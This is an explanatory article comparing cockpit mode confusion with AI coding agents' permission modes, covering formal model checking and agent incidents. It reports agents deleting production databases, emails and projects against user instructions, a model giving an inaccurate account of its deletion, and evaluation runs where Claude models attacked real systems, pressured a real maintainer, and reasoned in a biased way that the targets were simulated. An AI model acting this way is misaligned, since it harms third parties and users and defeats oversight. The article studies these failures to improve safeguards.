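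These messages are weak evidence about the cause. The model wrote them after the deletion, and it could have reread the rule when Lemkin questioned it. It also wrote that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin then restored it. The same caution applies to its widely repeated statement that it had "panicked". The model most likely still had access to the instruction and did not follow it, but nobody has published a log that would confirm this.

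Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also began work on a planning mode that doesn't change code, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025). Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it protects live data even when the user and the agent are both wrong about a freeze. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

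### An instruction lost from an inbox

Compaction does appear in the first-hand account of another incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk.

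In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The routine was reliable only while the whole job fitted in the context window, and nobody had written down that limit. Her success with the test inbox was therefore no evidence about the real one, much as a Patriot battery's accuracy over a few hours did not predict its accuracy after 100 hours.

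Yue was not certain of the whole cause. She had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's configuration files, but said she might have missed something. A screenshot described by Willison shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. Compaction doesn't explain this, because she sent these messages after the instruction she believed the agent had lost. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and not followed them. It isn't clear from Yue's posts which happened.

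She stopped the run by hurrying to the computer and killing the processes, the only hard control she had. Afterwards, the agent told her it had saved the approval requirement in its memory as a "hard rule". The rule was still a soft instruction, although it may be less likely to disappear during compaction in a memory file than in the conversation.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier treats a limit the user types, such as "don't push", as a reason to block the command. But it looks for the limit in the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. A limit can also lose influence over a long session even while its text remains in the conversation.

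### When the agent is wrong about its own permissions

The harness stores the permission state, and the model has only text about it. The two can differ in several ways besides compaction.

The permission state can change after the model has read about it. When a Claude Code session enters auto mode, the harness suspends broad allow rules, such as one that approves every shell command, and restores them when the session leaves auto mode. A command that ran without review a minute earlier may therefore go to the classifier, even though neither the user nor the agent has edited a rule.

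An agent's configuration file can also list a different permission mode from the one the agent runs in. Agents sometimes hand part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. A developer can define a subagent with `acceptEdits`, but if the main session is in plan mode, the subagent runs in plan mode too. Anthropic does this so that an agent can't avoid the review of its plan by delegating a task. Anyone who reads only the subagent's definition will therefore expect the wrong behavior.

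True and false messages can also look alike. In one of Yan's cases, Claude Code added a note to a tool's output that wrongly attributed changes in some files to the user or another program, with an instruction not to mention this to the user. A subagent flagged the note as a likely attack. In a Codex case, a user had agreed to a review, but the harness rejected it because the consent arrived through another task's output.

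Such mistakes can do the most damage when an instruction forbids the action but nothing enforces it. In another of Yan's cases, a command to move some folders failed, and the agent then deleted the originals, destroying five projects. The user had relied on written guidance that a move should never become a deletion, but no code enforced it.

Yue's incident is harder to classify because OpenClaw's harness let the agent delete emails from the start, and only Yue's instruction required it to wait. If compaction removed that instruction, the agent was then right about its technical permissions but wrong about what Yue had authorized. In the earlier notation, *b* = *m* for the agent and *b* ≠ *m* for her.

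Some limits, such as "wait until I review before deploying", end when a condition is met. An agent could wrongly conclude that the review had taken place, so Anthropic's classifier keeps the limit in force until the user lifts it in a later message.

### Testing the comparison with pilots

Users can misread an AI agent's permission state for much the same reasons that pilots misread cockpit modes. Both can change without a command from the user, and both are shown by short labels. Cockpit studies suggest that people will often overlook those labels, although the studies did not include users of coding agents.

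In one respect, though, a permission mode is more like a plant's bypass than a flight mode, because nothing looks wrong until the agent proposes an action that should have needed approval. This may help explain why so many of Yan's users discovered the problem by seeing the damage.

Agents also leave less time to react. Air Inter 148's crew had about 47 seconds to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A person could hardly read and understand the command in that time, let alone stop it. Watching the agent more closely is therefore a poor remedy for fast, irreversible commands, which have to be checked before they run.

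Wang and colleagues reviewed 695 incidents from two public databases and found 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when people were involved at each step and when the agent worked alone. The researchers argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's set-up as well as the model. The counts include only incidents that reached the databases, so they don't show which set-up fails most often.

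Earlier research on supervising automation concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Airline pilots learn their aircraft's modes before they fly passengers, even if that training leaves gaps. Many people who use agents have had no comparable training, and an update can change the mode their next session starts in. Yan's users were mostly experienced developers, and they still struggled to tell an enforced rule from one that was only written down.

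Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied 20 computer science students who were new to delegating work to agents. Each used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Students trusted the agent least (3.10 out of 5) and most wanted it to ask first (4.65) when it drafted and sent an email to a professor. They regretted actions they had not been able to preview even when they rated the result a success. The researchers compare this with the surprises that Sarter and Woods documented in cockpits.

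The students' experience resembles mode confusion, but they had not misread a mode. They had asked for help in ordinary language, and the agent took an action they would have wanted to see first. New pilots in the 737 study made the reverse mistake when they set a target and wrongly expected the aircraft to act. The student sample is also small, and students in other subjects might react differently.

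Ordinary language can be ambiguous in ways that a dial can't. "33" had two possible meanings on the A320, and the crew could in principle have learned both. The Gemini CLI user who lost thousands of notes had written an unpunctuated request to leave recent files alone, show the old ones first and then delete. A commenter on the report noted that the request could be misread. Yan therefore counts the incident as both an unclear instruction and a missing confirmation step.

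The harness's main advantage is that it can block an action outright. Sarter and Woods doubted that a cockpit could block wrong actions, because that would require knowing what the pilot intended. A deny rule avoids this problem because it applies whatever the agent's reasons. For example, a user can forbid an agent in advance from ever deleting a certain database.

An agent, like a pilot changing altitude, often has several ways to reach the same result. Anthropic warns that a rule protecting a folder stops the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but not a script the agent runs that opens the files itself. Limiting access to the resource is more reliable than blocking commands by their wording. If the agent's account can't reach a database, or has no right to delete it, every way of deleting it fails, including those nobody thought to list.

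## Checking a design for mode confusion before release

The users in Yan's cases discovered their misunderstandings when something went wrong. A designer can find some of these earlier. An autopilot's mode logic and an agent's permission system both consist of rules for what each event does in each state, so a computer can compare those rules with what a user probably believes.

### Two state machines and a search

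Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes a method with four steps:

1. Write the system as a *state machine*, which is a list of possible states with rules for how each event changes them. Only the mode changes matter. To study how an aircraft levels off, for example, the machine needs to record that the aircraft is close to its target altitude but not the altitude itself.
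2. Write the operator's *mental model*, meaning what the operator expects the system to do, as a second state machine. It is usually simpler than the first.
3. State what it means for the two machines to agree.
4. Feed both machines the same events, in every possible order, and look for a point where they disagree.

A program called a model checker does the fourth step. *Model checking* means searching every state a system can reach to test whether a stated condition holds in all of them. The search ends because the number of states is finite, even though the number of possible event sequences is not. If the condition fails in some state, the program prints a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that leads to that state.

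As before, *m* is the actual mode and *b* is the operator's belief about it. The operator's model leaves out detail, so let *f* be a function that translates the system's state into the operator's simpler terms. The two machines agree if

*b* = *f*(*m*) in every reachable state.

The usual alternative is to have test pilots fly a prototype in a simulator. A test pilot represents an airline pilot better than any state machine does, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial search of the real system. He recommends using both methods.

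### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had leveled off at 2,100 feet and received a clearance to climb to 5,000.

The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed the altitude capture mode, and started a climb at about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that varies the climb rate to keep the airspeed constant. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to enter a leveling-off mode, ALT CAP. Entering ALT CAP disarmed the capture mode.

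A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode, with nothing armed to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." It had armed and then disarmed itself, and the only sign was that "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the mode display. The captain pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

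Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables, the pitch mode *p* and whether capture is armed, *c*. His model of the pilot has one variable, *b*, which is true if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude. The imagined pilot thinks that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns capture off. The agreement condition is

*b* = (*c* or *p* = ALT CAP).

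The model checker took 0.24 seconds to find this counterexample:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

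Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by examining a formal specification by hand, and had proposed a repair. Rushby added their repair to his model and ran the search again. This run found a new disagreement, and the next run found another.

| Change to the design | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Keep capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold | The pilot arms capture, then presses altitude hold. The autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed. |
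| Also let the altitude hold button suspend capture without disarming it | The pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The pilot expects no level-off, but the aircraft levels off anyway. |
| Also ignore the capture button during ALT CAP | No disagreement in any reachable state. |

The final design has only seven reachable states. Three of the pitch modes can each occur with capture armed or disarmed, which gives six states, and ALT CAP, which occurs only with capture armed, gives the seventh.

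Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals for the autopilot, but they did not report the conflict with altitude hold. Rushby found it with almost no effort, which is the best argument for automating the check. A designer can rerun the whole search after every change, whereas someone reviewing a repair by hand is likely to focus on the problem it was meant to solve.

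Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips *b* at random, and the search then found many disagreements. These no longer affected the pilot's actions once he added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the modeled pilot check it before every action. This result depends on the pilot always checking the light, and the eye-tracking studies suggest that real pilots would not.

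Rushby does not know whether his rules match a real MD-88. They also deliberately allow impossible sequences, such as an aircraft reaching its altitude before getting near it. If the two machines agree across a set of sequences that includes all the real ones, they agree across the real ones too. The check occasionally gives a false alarm, which the designer can remove by adding detail.

### A display that leaves out what the pilot needs

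A designer can sometimes show that no mental model would be good enough. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, examined the autopilot of another widely used airliner. Suppose it is climbing to 27,000 feet and enters its capture mode at 25,000. At 26,000 feet, the pilot selects a new altitude:

- If the pilot selects 26,500 feet, the aircraft climbs to it and levels off.
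- If the pilot selects 25,500 feet, the aircraft descends to it and levels off.
- If the pilot selects 24,500 feet, the aircraft climbs without limit.

The autopilot compares the new altitude with the altitude at which it entered capture mode, but it does not display the latter. Rushby first tested the belief that the autopilot always goes to the selected altitude, then the rule in the training manual. Both failed, in opposite cases. No other rule based on the display could succeed, because the same display can precede different behavior. In 1989, a crew selected 24,000 feet during a capture and climbed to 28,500 before a controller asked about their altitude.

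### Six features that invite confusion

A designer who has no mental model to test can start by checking the system's rules for features that have confused people before. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) lists six such features identified by Leveson and colleagues. The table adds examples from aircraft and Claude Code.

| Feature | Aircraft example | Claude Code example |
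|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous interface:** users can easily misread a display or input | "33" on the A320 | "Don't ask" mode, which refuses actions it would otherwise ask about |
| **Inconsistent behavior:** similar situations need different responses | "ADD DRAG" requires the pilot to act, but "REDUCE DRAG" does not | Shift+Tab changes the mode, except when it approves a finished plan |
| **Indirect mode change:** the mode changes without a direct command | An aircraft that is too fast in a descent levels off by itself | Prompts return after the classifier blocks several actions |
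| **Operator authority limit:** the system ignores or overrides a command | An autopilot that ignores the capture button during ALT CAP | A project's settings file asks for bypass mode, but the session starts in manual |
| **Unintended side effect:** an action does more than the user meant | Turning the MD-88's vertical speed wheel cancels the level-off | Approving one prompted action resumes auto mode |
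| **Lack of feedback:** the interface doesn't show what happened | The mode label stays the same when the descending aircraft levels off | A user controlling a session from a phone isn't shown that it has entered bypass mode |

An indirect mode change is the same as an uncommanded one. The drag and descent examples come from *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, in which Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues analyzed a partly invented flight management system based on the MD-11's.

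In the last Claude Code example, a session runs on one computer and the user follows it on Anthropic's website or in the mobile app. The menu there normally shows the session's mode, but according to Anthropic, the session never reports bypass mode, so switching to it at the terminal doesn't change the menu.

Reviewers can use the list to decide where to look, but not to determine whether a feature is a mistake. Rushby's last repair removed a disagreement by making the autopilot ignore a button, and that kind of feature is on the list. A pilot who doesn't know about this rule might think the button has failed.

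Leveson's group later concluded that examining the software's rules was not enough without at least a simple model of what the user expects. Rodriguez and colleagues took their model from a pilot's guide, compared it with the specification, and found that the two gave different conditions for moving from cruise to early descent. Software companies could compare their documentation with their code in the same way. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapted a general hazard analysis method to systems that people and automation control together.

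### Twenty-one ways into one mode

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, used the search to explore a design. They gave the tools a statement they expected to be false, such as "the system never enters this mode". Each counterexample showed a way into the mode, which they added to a list of exceptions. They then searched again, until the tools found no more counterexamples.

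They analyzed a realistic specification of a flight guidance system, which calculates the pitch and roll commands for an aircraft. One of its modes, ROLL, takes over when the pilot or the system cancels another mode. The pilot never selects ROLL directly, so it's hard to see all the ways it can become active.

The researchers started with 19 ways they knew of. When they checked these, they found exceptions they had missed. For example, pressing one switch while the mode display was off should have led to ROLL, but it led to heading mode if someone pressed the heading switch at the same time. They then searched for ways not on the list and found two more.

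None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, and the study doesn't show that any of them would have confused a pilot. But people who knew the specification well had been unable to list every way into the mode, so they could not have checked each one for danger.

The same question applies to any mode in which an agent acts without a person's approval. Anthropic's documentation describes at least seven ways for a terminal session to enter Claude Code's auto mode: a launch flag, a settings file, the built-in default, Shift+Tab, an option in a command prompt, approval of a plan, and approval of an action after repeated blocks. This is a hand count, like the one that missed two for ROLL, so a search of the actual mode logic might find more.

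### A worked example: plan mode with bypass available

The following example is based on Claude Code's documentation, not on a test of the program. A user believes that plan mode never writes to a file without approval.

As of September 2026, Anthropic's documentation contradicts this belief for some sessions. Claude Code protects certain paths, such as the `.git` folder that holds a project's history. It automatically approves writes to them only in bypass mode and in plan-mode sessions where bypass mode is available.

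The exception extends beyond protected paths. In those plan-mode sessions, the harness doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks, so almost any edit or shell command the agent attempts will run without a prompt. The agent is "still instructed to plan without editing", so the label "plan mode on" describes a hard control in some sessions and only a soft instruction in these.

Bypass mode can be available without being active. The launch flag `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` adds it to the Shift+Tab cycle but starts the session in another mode. A user can also make it available in every session by choosing it as the default in their personal settings.

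To keep the example small, assume that:

- an administrator has turned auto mode off, so no classifier reviews commands
- the user has set up no rules or hooks
- the user reads the status bar after every key press and understands the other modes.

The harness's state is then a pair (*l*, *a*), where *l* is the label on the status bar and *a* records whether bypass mode is available. The user's model contains only *l*. The table shows what happens when the agent tries to write to a protected path.

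| Label, *l* | Bypass available, *a* | Next label after Shift+Tab | What the harness does | What the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Accept edits | Asks | Asks |
| Accept edits | No | Plan | Asks | Asks |
| Plan | No | Manual | Asks | Asks |
| Manual | Yes | Accept edits | Asks | Asks |
| Accept edits | Yes | Plan | Asks | Asks |
| **Plan** | **Yes** | Bypass | **Writes** | **Asks** |
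| Bypass | Yes | Manual | Writes | Writes |

Let *h*(*l*, *a*) be what the harness does and *g*(*l*) what the user expects. The two agree if *h*(*l*, *a*) = *g*(*l*) in every reachable state. This condition fails in only one row.

If the session starts in manual mode with bypass available, the shortest sequence that exposes the disagreement has three events:

1. The user presses Shift+Tab, and the label changes to "accept edits".
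2. The user presses Shift+Tab again, and the label changes to "plan".
3. The agent attempts the write, which the harness runs without asking.

The shortest sequence has three events, because reaching plan mode from manual takes two key presses and the disagreement has no visible effect until the agent attempts a write. If the model also includes the `/plan` command, which enters plan mode in one step, the shortest sequence has two events. If bypass is unavailable at launch, the disagreement can't occur, because the user can't make bypass available later.

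Comparing only the labels would have found nothing, since the user reads the label correctly throughout. Plan mode is effectively two modes with the same label. A user who relies on the label alone cannot be right about both, because *g*(plan) has one value while *h*(plan, no) and *h*(plan, yes) differ. The autopilot that did not display its capture altitude had the same defect.

A Claude Code user may at least remember how the session started. The user also gets a clue when the agent presents its finished plan, because one of the options offers to switch to "BYPASS PERMISSIONS", but by then the agent could already have written to the file.

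The designers could make plan mode block writes in every session, which would change the sixth row to "asks" and make all seven rows match. Or they could give the unenforced version a different label, so that users could learn the difference. The first change is safer because it protects people who don't read the label, but it would interrupt anyone who relies on planning without prompts.

Even without either change, deny and ask rules still apply in these sessions. An administrator can also disable bypass mode, which rules out the cases in the last four rows of the table.

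### What a clean result leaves open

A search that finds no disagreement shows only that the design is safe for the beliefs someone thought to test. Miller and Potts note that designers and operators may form different mental models of a system because they use it for different purposes. One person's model also changes, because users learn and forget, and during a task they draw only on the knowledge they think is relevant (Bredereke and Lankenau, *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, 2004). *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate mental model as a challenge.

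This objection is weaker than it appears, because the aim is to find bad designs, and a plausible belief is enough for that. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that a problem found with an imperfect model may well recur with other people. For example, a designer can guess without interviewing users that some of them expect plan mode only to plan.

Designers are less likely to miss a user's belief if they test several mental models, including one based on the documentation and one based only on the labels. Rushby suggests checking a mental model of one aircraft against another aircraft to find what pilots need to relearn. The same check would work for software updates. A user who learned an earlier version of Claude Code may expect a new session to start in manual mode, and comparing that expectation with the current rules would show where it is wrong.

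Soft instructions are harder to put in a state machine than keyboard commands. The documentation specifies which mode comes next when a user presses Shift+Tab, but no rule determines what the language model will do after a user types "don't edit anything yet".

An accurate model lets the agent either follow a soft instruction or not. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion, either outcome is consistent with the mental model of users who know they can't predict what the system will do. Only users who are certain that the agent will follow the instruction have a mental model that disagrees with the system. The check will therefore produce a counterexample for every soft instruction that someone treats as a guarantee. These counterexamples show where a hard control is needed, but not how often the instruction would fail.

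For the same reason, the search can verify the harness but not the language model's judgment. In the worked example, the agent may attempt a write at any moment, even though its instructions forbid it. If the harness still blocks every write, the block doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. But the search can't show that an agent will choose sensibly among the actions it is allowed to take, or that a classifier will approve the right ones. A model of the harness can also differ from the harness's actual code. In Yan's Gemini CLI case, the listed deny rules did not apply to shell commands, so a search based on the documentation would have missed the failure.

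### What testing with people adds

Formal analysis can find a disagreement between the automation and its operator, but it can't show whether people will notice it or recover from it. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) modeled an autopilot of their own design and searched for automatic changes that could leave the pilot with a wrong belief. They found three and staged them in a simulator for ten general aviation pilots.

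| What the autopilot did | What happened in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Began to climb from level flight because the aircraft was near its maximum speed | Eight pilots did not notice, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. |
| Disconnected itself when the aircraft went too fast, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm | All ten noticed, but three did not manage the situation correctly. |
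| Leveled off during a descent because its safety response conflicted with the selected altitude | All ten noticed, but only one said he had understood why. |

The three conflicts had the same structure in the formal analysis, so it gave no reason to repair one before another. The experiment was small and its pilots were not airline crews, but it did give a reason, because a conflict that eight of ten people miss is a strong candidate for the first repair. The researchers had used the formal analysis to choose which three situations to stage, out of all those a pilot might meet in an hour's flying.

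Tests with users can also provide the user beliefs for the next search. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* describes a proposal to build mental models from questionnaires, then refine and check them until the smallest safe one remains. For a coding agent, a team could run sessions with and without bypass available, and ask users who have just entered plan mode what will happen if the agent tries to edit a file. Users who give the same answer in both sessions have not noticed the difference, and their reasons might suggest a better label.

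## How systems and agents judge what environment they are in

The searches in the previous section assume that a system's readings are correct. An autopilot with consistent mode logic will still do the wrong thing if its altitude reading is wrong. Aircraft infer their setting from sensors, and AI agents infer it mostly from text. If they infer it wrongly, both can activate a function in the wrong setting or fail to activate one that is needed.

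### Two aircraft that misjudged air and ground

On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people aboard, was approaching Amsterdam at about 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the autothrottle took its height from that altimeter. With the flaps extended, the false reading met the conditions for activating a mode that cuts thrust to idle just before touchdown.

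The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept the aircraft on the glideslope by raising the nose. Because the engines stayed at idle, this slowed the aircraft. The crew had joined the glideslope from above and needed little thrust at first, so nothing seemed wrong. The mode display showed "RETARD", but the pilots did not react to the label or to the falling airspeed until a stall warning sounded at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle pulled them back when he let go. The aircraft crashed about 1.5 kilometers short of the runway, and nine people died. Sixteen years earlier, most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods' study had failed to allow for an autothrottle that moves the levers against the pilot's input.

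Lufthansa flight 2904 had the opposite problem. The Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on September 14, 1993, but its software did not register the landing for several seconds. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that press the wheels onto the runway, could deploy only if both main landing gear legs carried weight or the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. The thrust reversers needed weight on both legs.

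The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed fast and with the right wing low. The right wheels touched first and slid on the wet surface without spinning up. The spoilers and reversers began to deploy only after the left wheels touched, about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two of the 70 people aboard died. Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions in the changing wind, so the delay in braking was one cause among several.

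The A320's designers had good reason to be strict about when thrust reversers could deploy. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people aboard died.

Both systems tested whether the aircraft was on or close to the ground. A stricter test would have helped at Amsterdam and made things worse at Warsaw. Suppose that each of two sensors wrongly indicates "ground" in the air with probability *p* and wrongly indicates "air" on the ground with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, the results are:

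| Rule for concluding "ground" | Chance of mistaking air for ground | Chance of mistaking ground for air |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | *p* | *q* |
| Both sensors must agree | *p*² | about 2*q* |
| Either sensor is enough | about 2*p* | *q*² |

Suppose two independent sensors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely indicating a landing and the same chance of missing a real one. Requiring them to agree cuts false detections to one in a million but raises missed landings to about two in a thousand. The 737 needed this agreement check because its autothrottle relied on a single altimeter even though a second, working one was available. The A320 needed another way to detect a landing, such as weight on one leg combined with a radio altimeter reading near zero.

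The calculation is too optimistic when the errors have a common cause. At Warsaw, the weather caused both of the spoilers' tests to fail. The crew landed on one leg of the landing gear because they expected wind, and the wheels did not spin up because of the rain.

### Security exercises that reached real companies

An AI agent can make the same two errors about whether a system is real or simulated. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's live systems during a test. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings.

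The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew this. Anthropic found three incidents at first and a fourth in August.

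| Model | What it took its target to be | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | It extracted data from a live database and, in one run, deleted a user's account. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database. |
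| An internal research model | Machines set up for other competitors | It broke into a real company's systems, then recognized the company and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It took control of an outside system and read one person's personal information. |

Attacking was the right action inside the exercise, but the models did it in a setting where it was wrong, so these were cases of out-of-context activation. The instructions also labeled the environment incorrectly and did not list the systems in scope.

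### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had attacked real systems because someone had told them they could not reach any. Anthropic called this belief "arguably" reasonable, but also wrote that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behavior.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or selectively interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

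The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they continued after the evidence changed. A person told that a telephone is a prop might reasonably dial a number, but should reconsider when a stranger answers. The September account is more reliable on why the models continued because it is based on experiments, while the July account was based mostly on the models' written reasoning.

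One of those experiments weakened a hopeful point in the July account, where Anthropic had noted that its most recent model, the internal one, stopped by itself when it recognized a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original decision looks more like luck than a dependable safeguard.

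Anthropic was investigating its own models in both accounts. It has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents. It published a review in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but this relied solely on a separate Anthropic report and did not result from the investigation.

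### Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence

The run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package worried Anthropic most. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the genuine security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

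To test whether the model could read such evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each output from the run, without the context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. The model's reasoning did not address that question for 27% of its actions, but for 72% it described the evidence as part of a simulation.

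The next experiments tested whether the model would have acted differently if it had read the evidence better. The researchers edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the run, then replayed the run from there. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, signs of a real system made it more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs.

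In the Turkish Airlines crash, a correct altitude reading would have kept the autothrottle out of its landing mode, whereas Mythos 5 kept going despite stronger evidence that the internet was real. Improving an agent's environment detection is therefore not enough if its actions don't depend on the result.

When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Without proof that the target was real, the model seems to have carried on, when it should have stopped unless it had good evidence of a simulation.

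A user message reminding the model to deal only with the systems named in its task also worked, but only briefly. The researchers varied how many turns the model took between this message and the harmful action.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
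| No reminder | 0% |

Compaction can't explain this decline, because the reminder was still in the model's context. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent actions outweigh an instruction it received slightly earlier. If so, a soft instruction at the start of a long job may have little influence hundreds of actions later, although the experiment measured only three turns.

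The model's stated doubts were also unstable. The researchers once asked it for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, with no new evidence. In 56% of similar exchanges where it had admitted some chance of harm, it reverted to certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

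It is harder to tell whether the model's statements were sincere. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also found signs of "this is real" in 44 of 234 places where the model called its surroundings simulated. Those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as inconclusive. The design lessons are the same either way, because the model continued the attack.

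Replays also have weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the responses in longer replays, and automated graders classified most of the results. Each replay begins after the model has taken many steps toward the attack, which may make the model more likely to continue. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### The same pattern in a British test

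In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the models had access to the open internet by design. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test conditions were deliberately permissive, so the incident can't be blamed on a misconfigured network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project and pressured the real person who maintained it. It referred to its targets as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

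The institute investigated separately from Anthropic, though the two shared findings. The long run had already been compacted, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) edited the summary the model would read next. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulated copy of the task or asked it about its situation.

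After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They note that such a limit would normally appear in the user's or system's instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

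The study also offers the clearest evidence of bias. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

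Other companies' models showed milder versions of the problem. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued attacking in conditions where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

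### How sure an agent has to be

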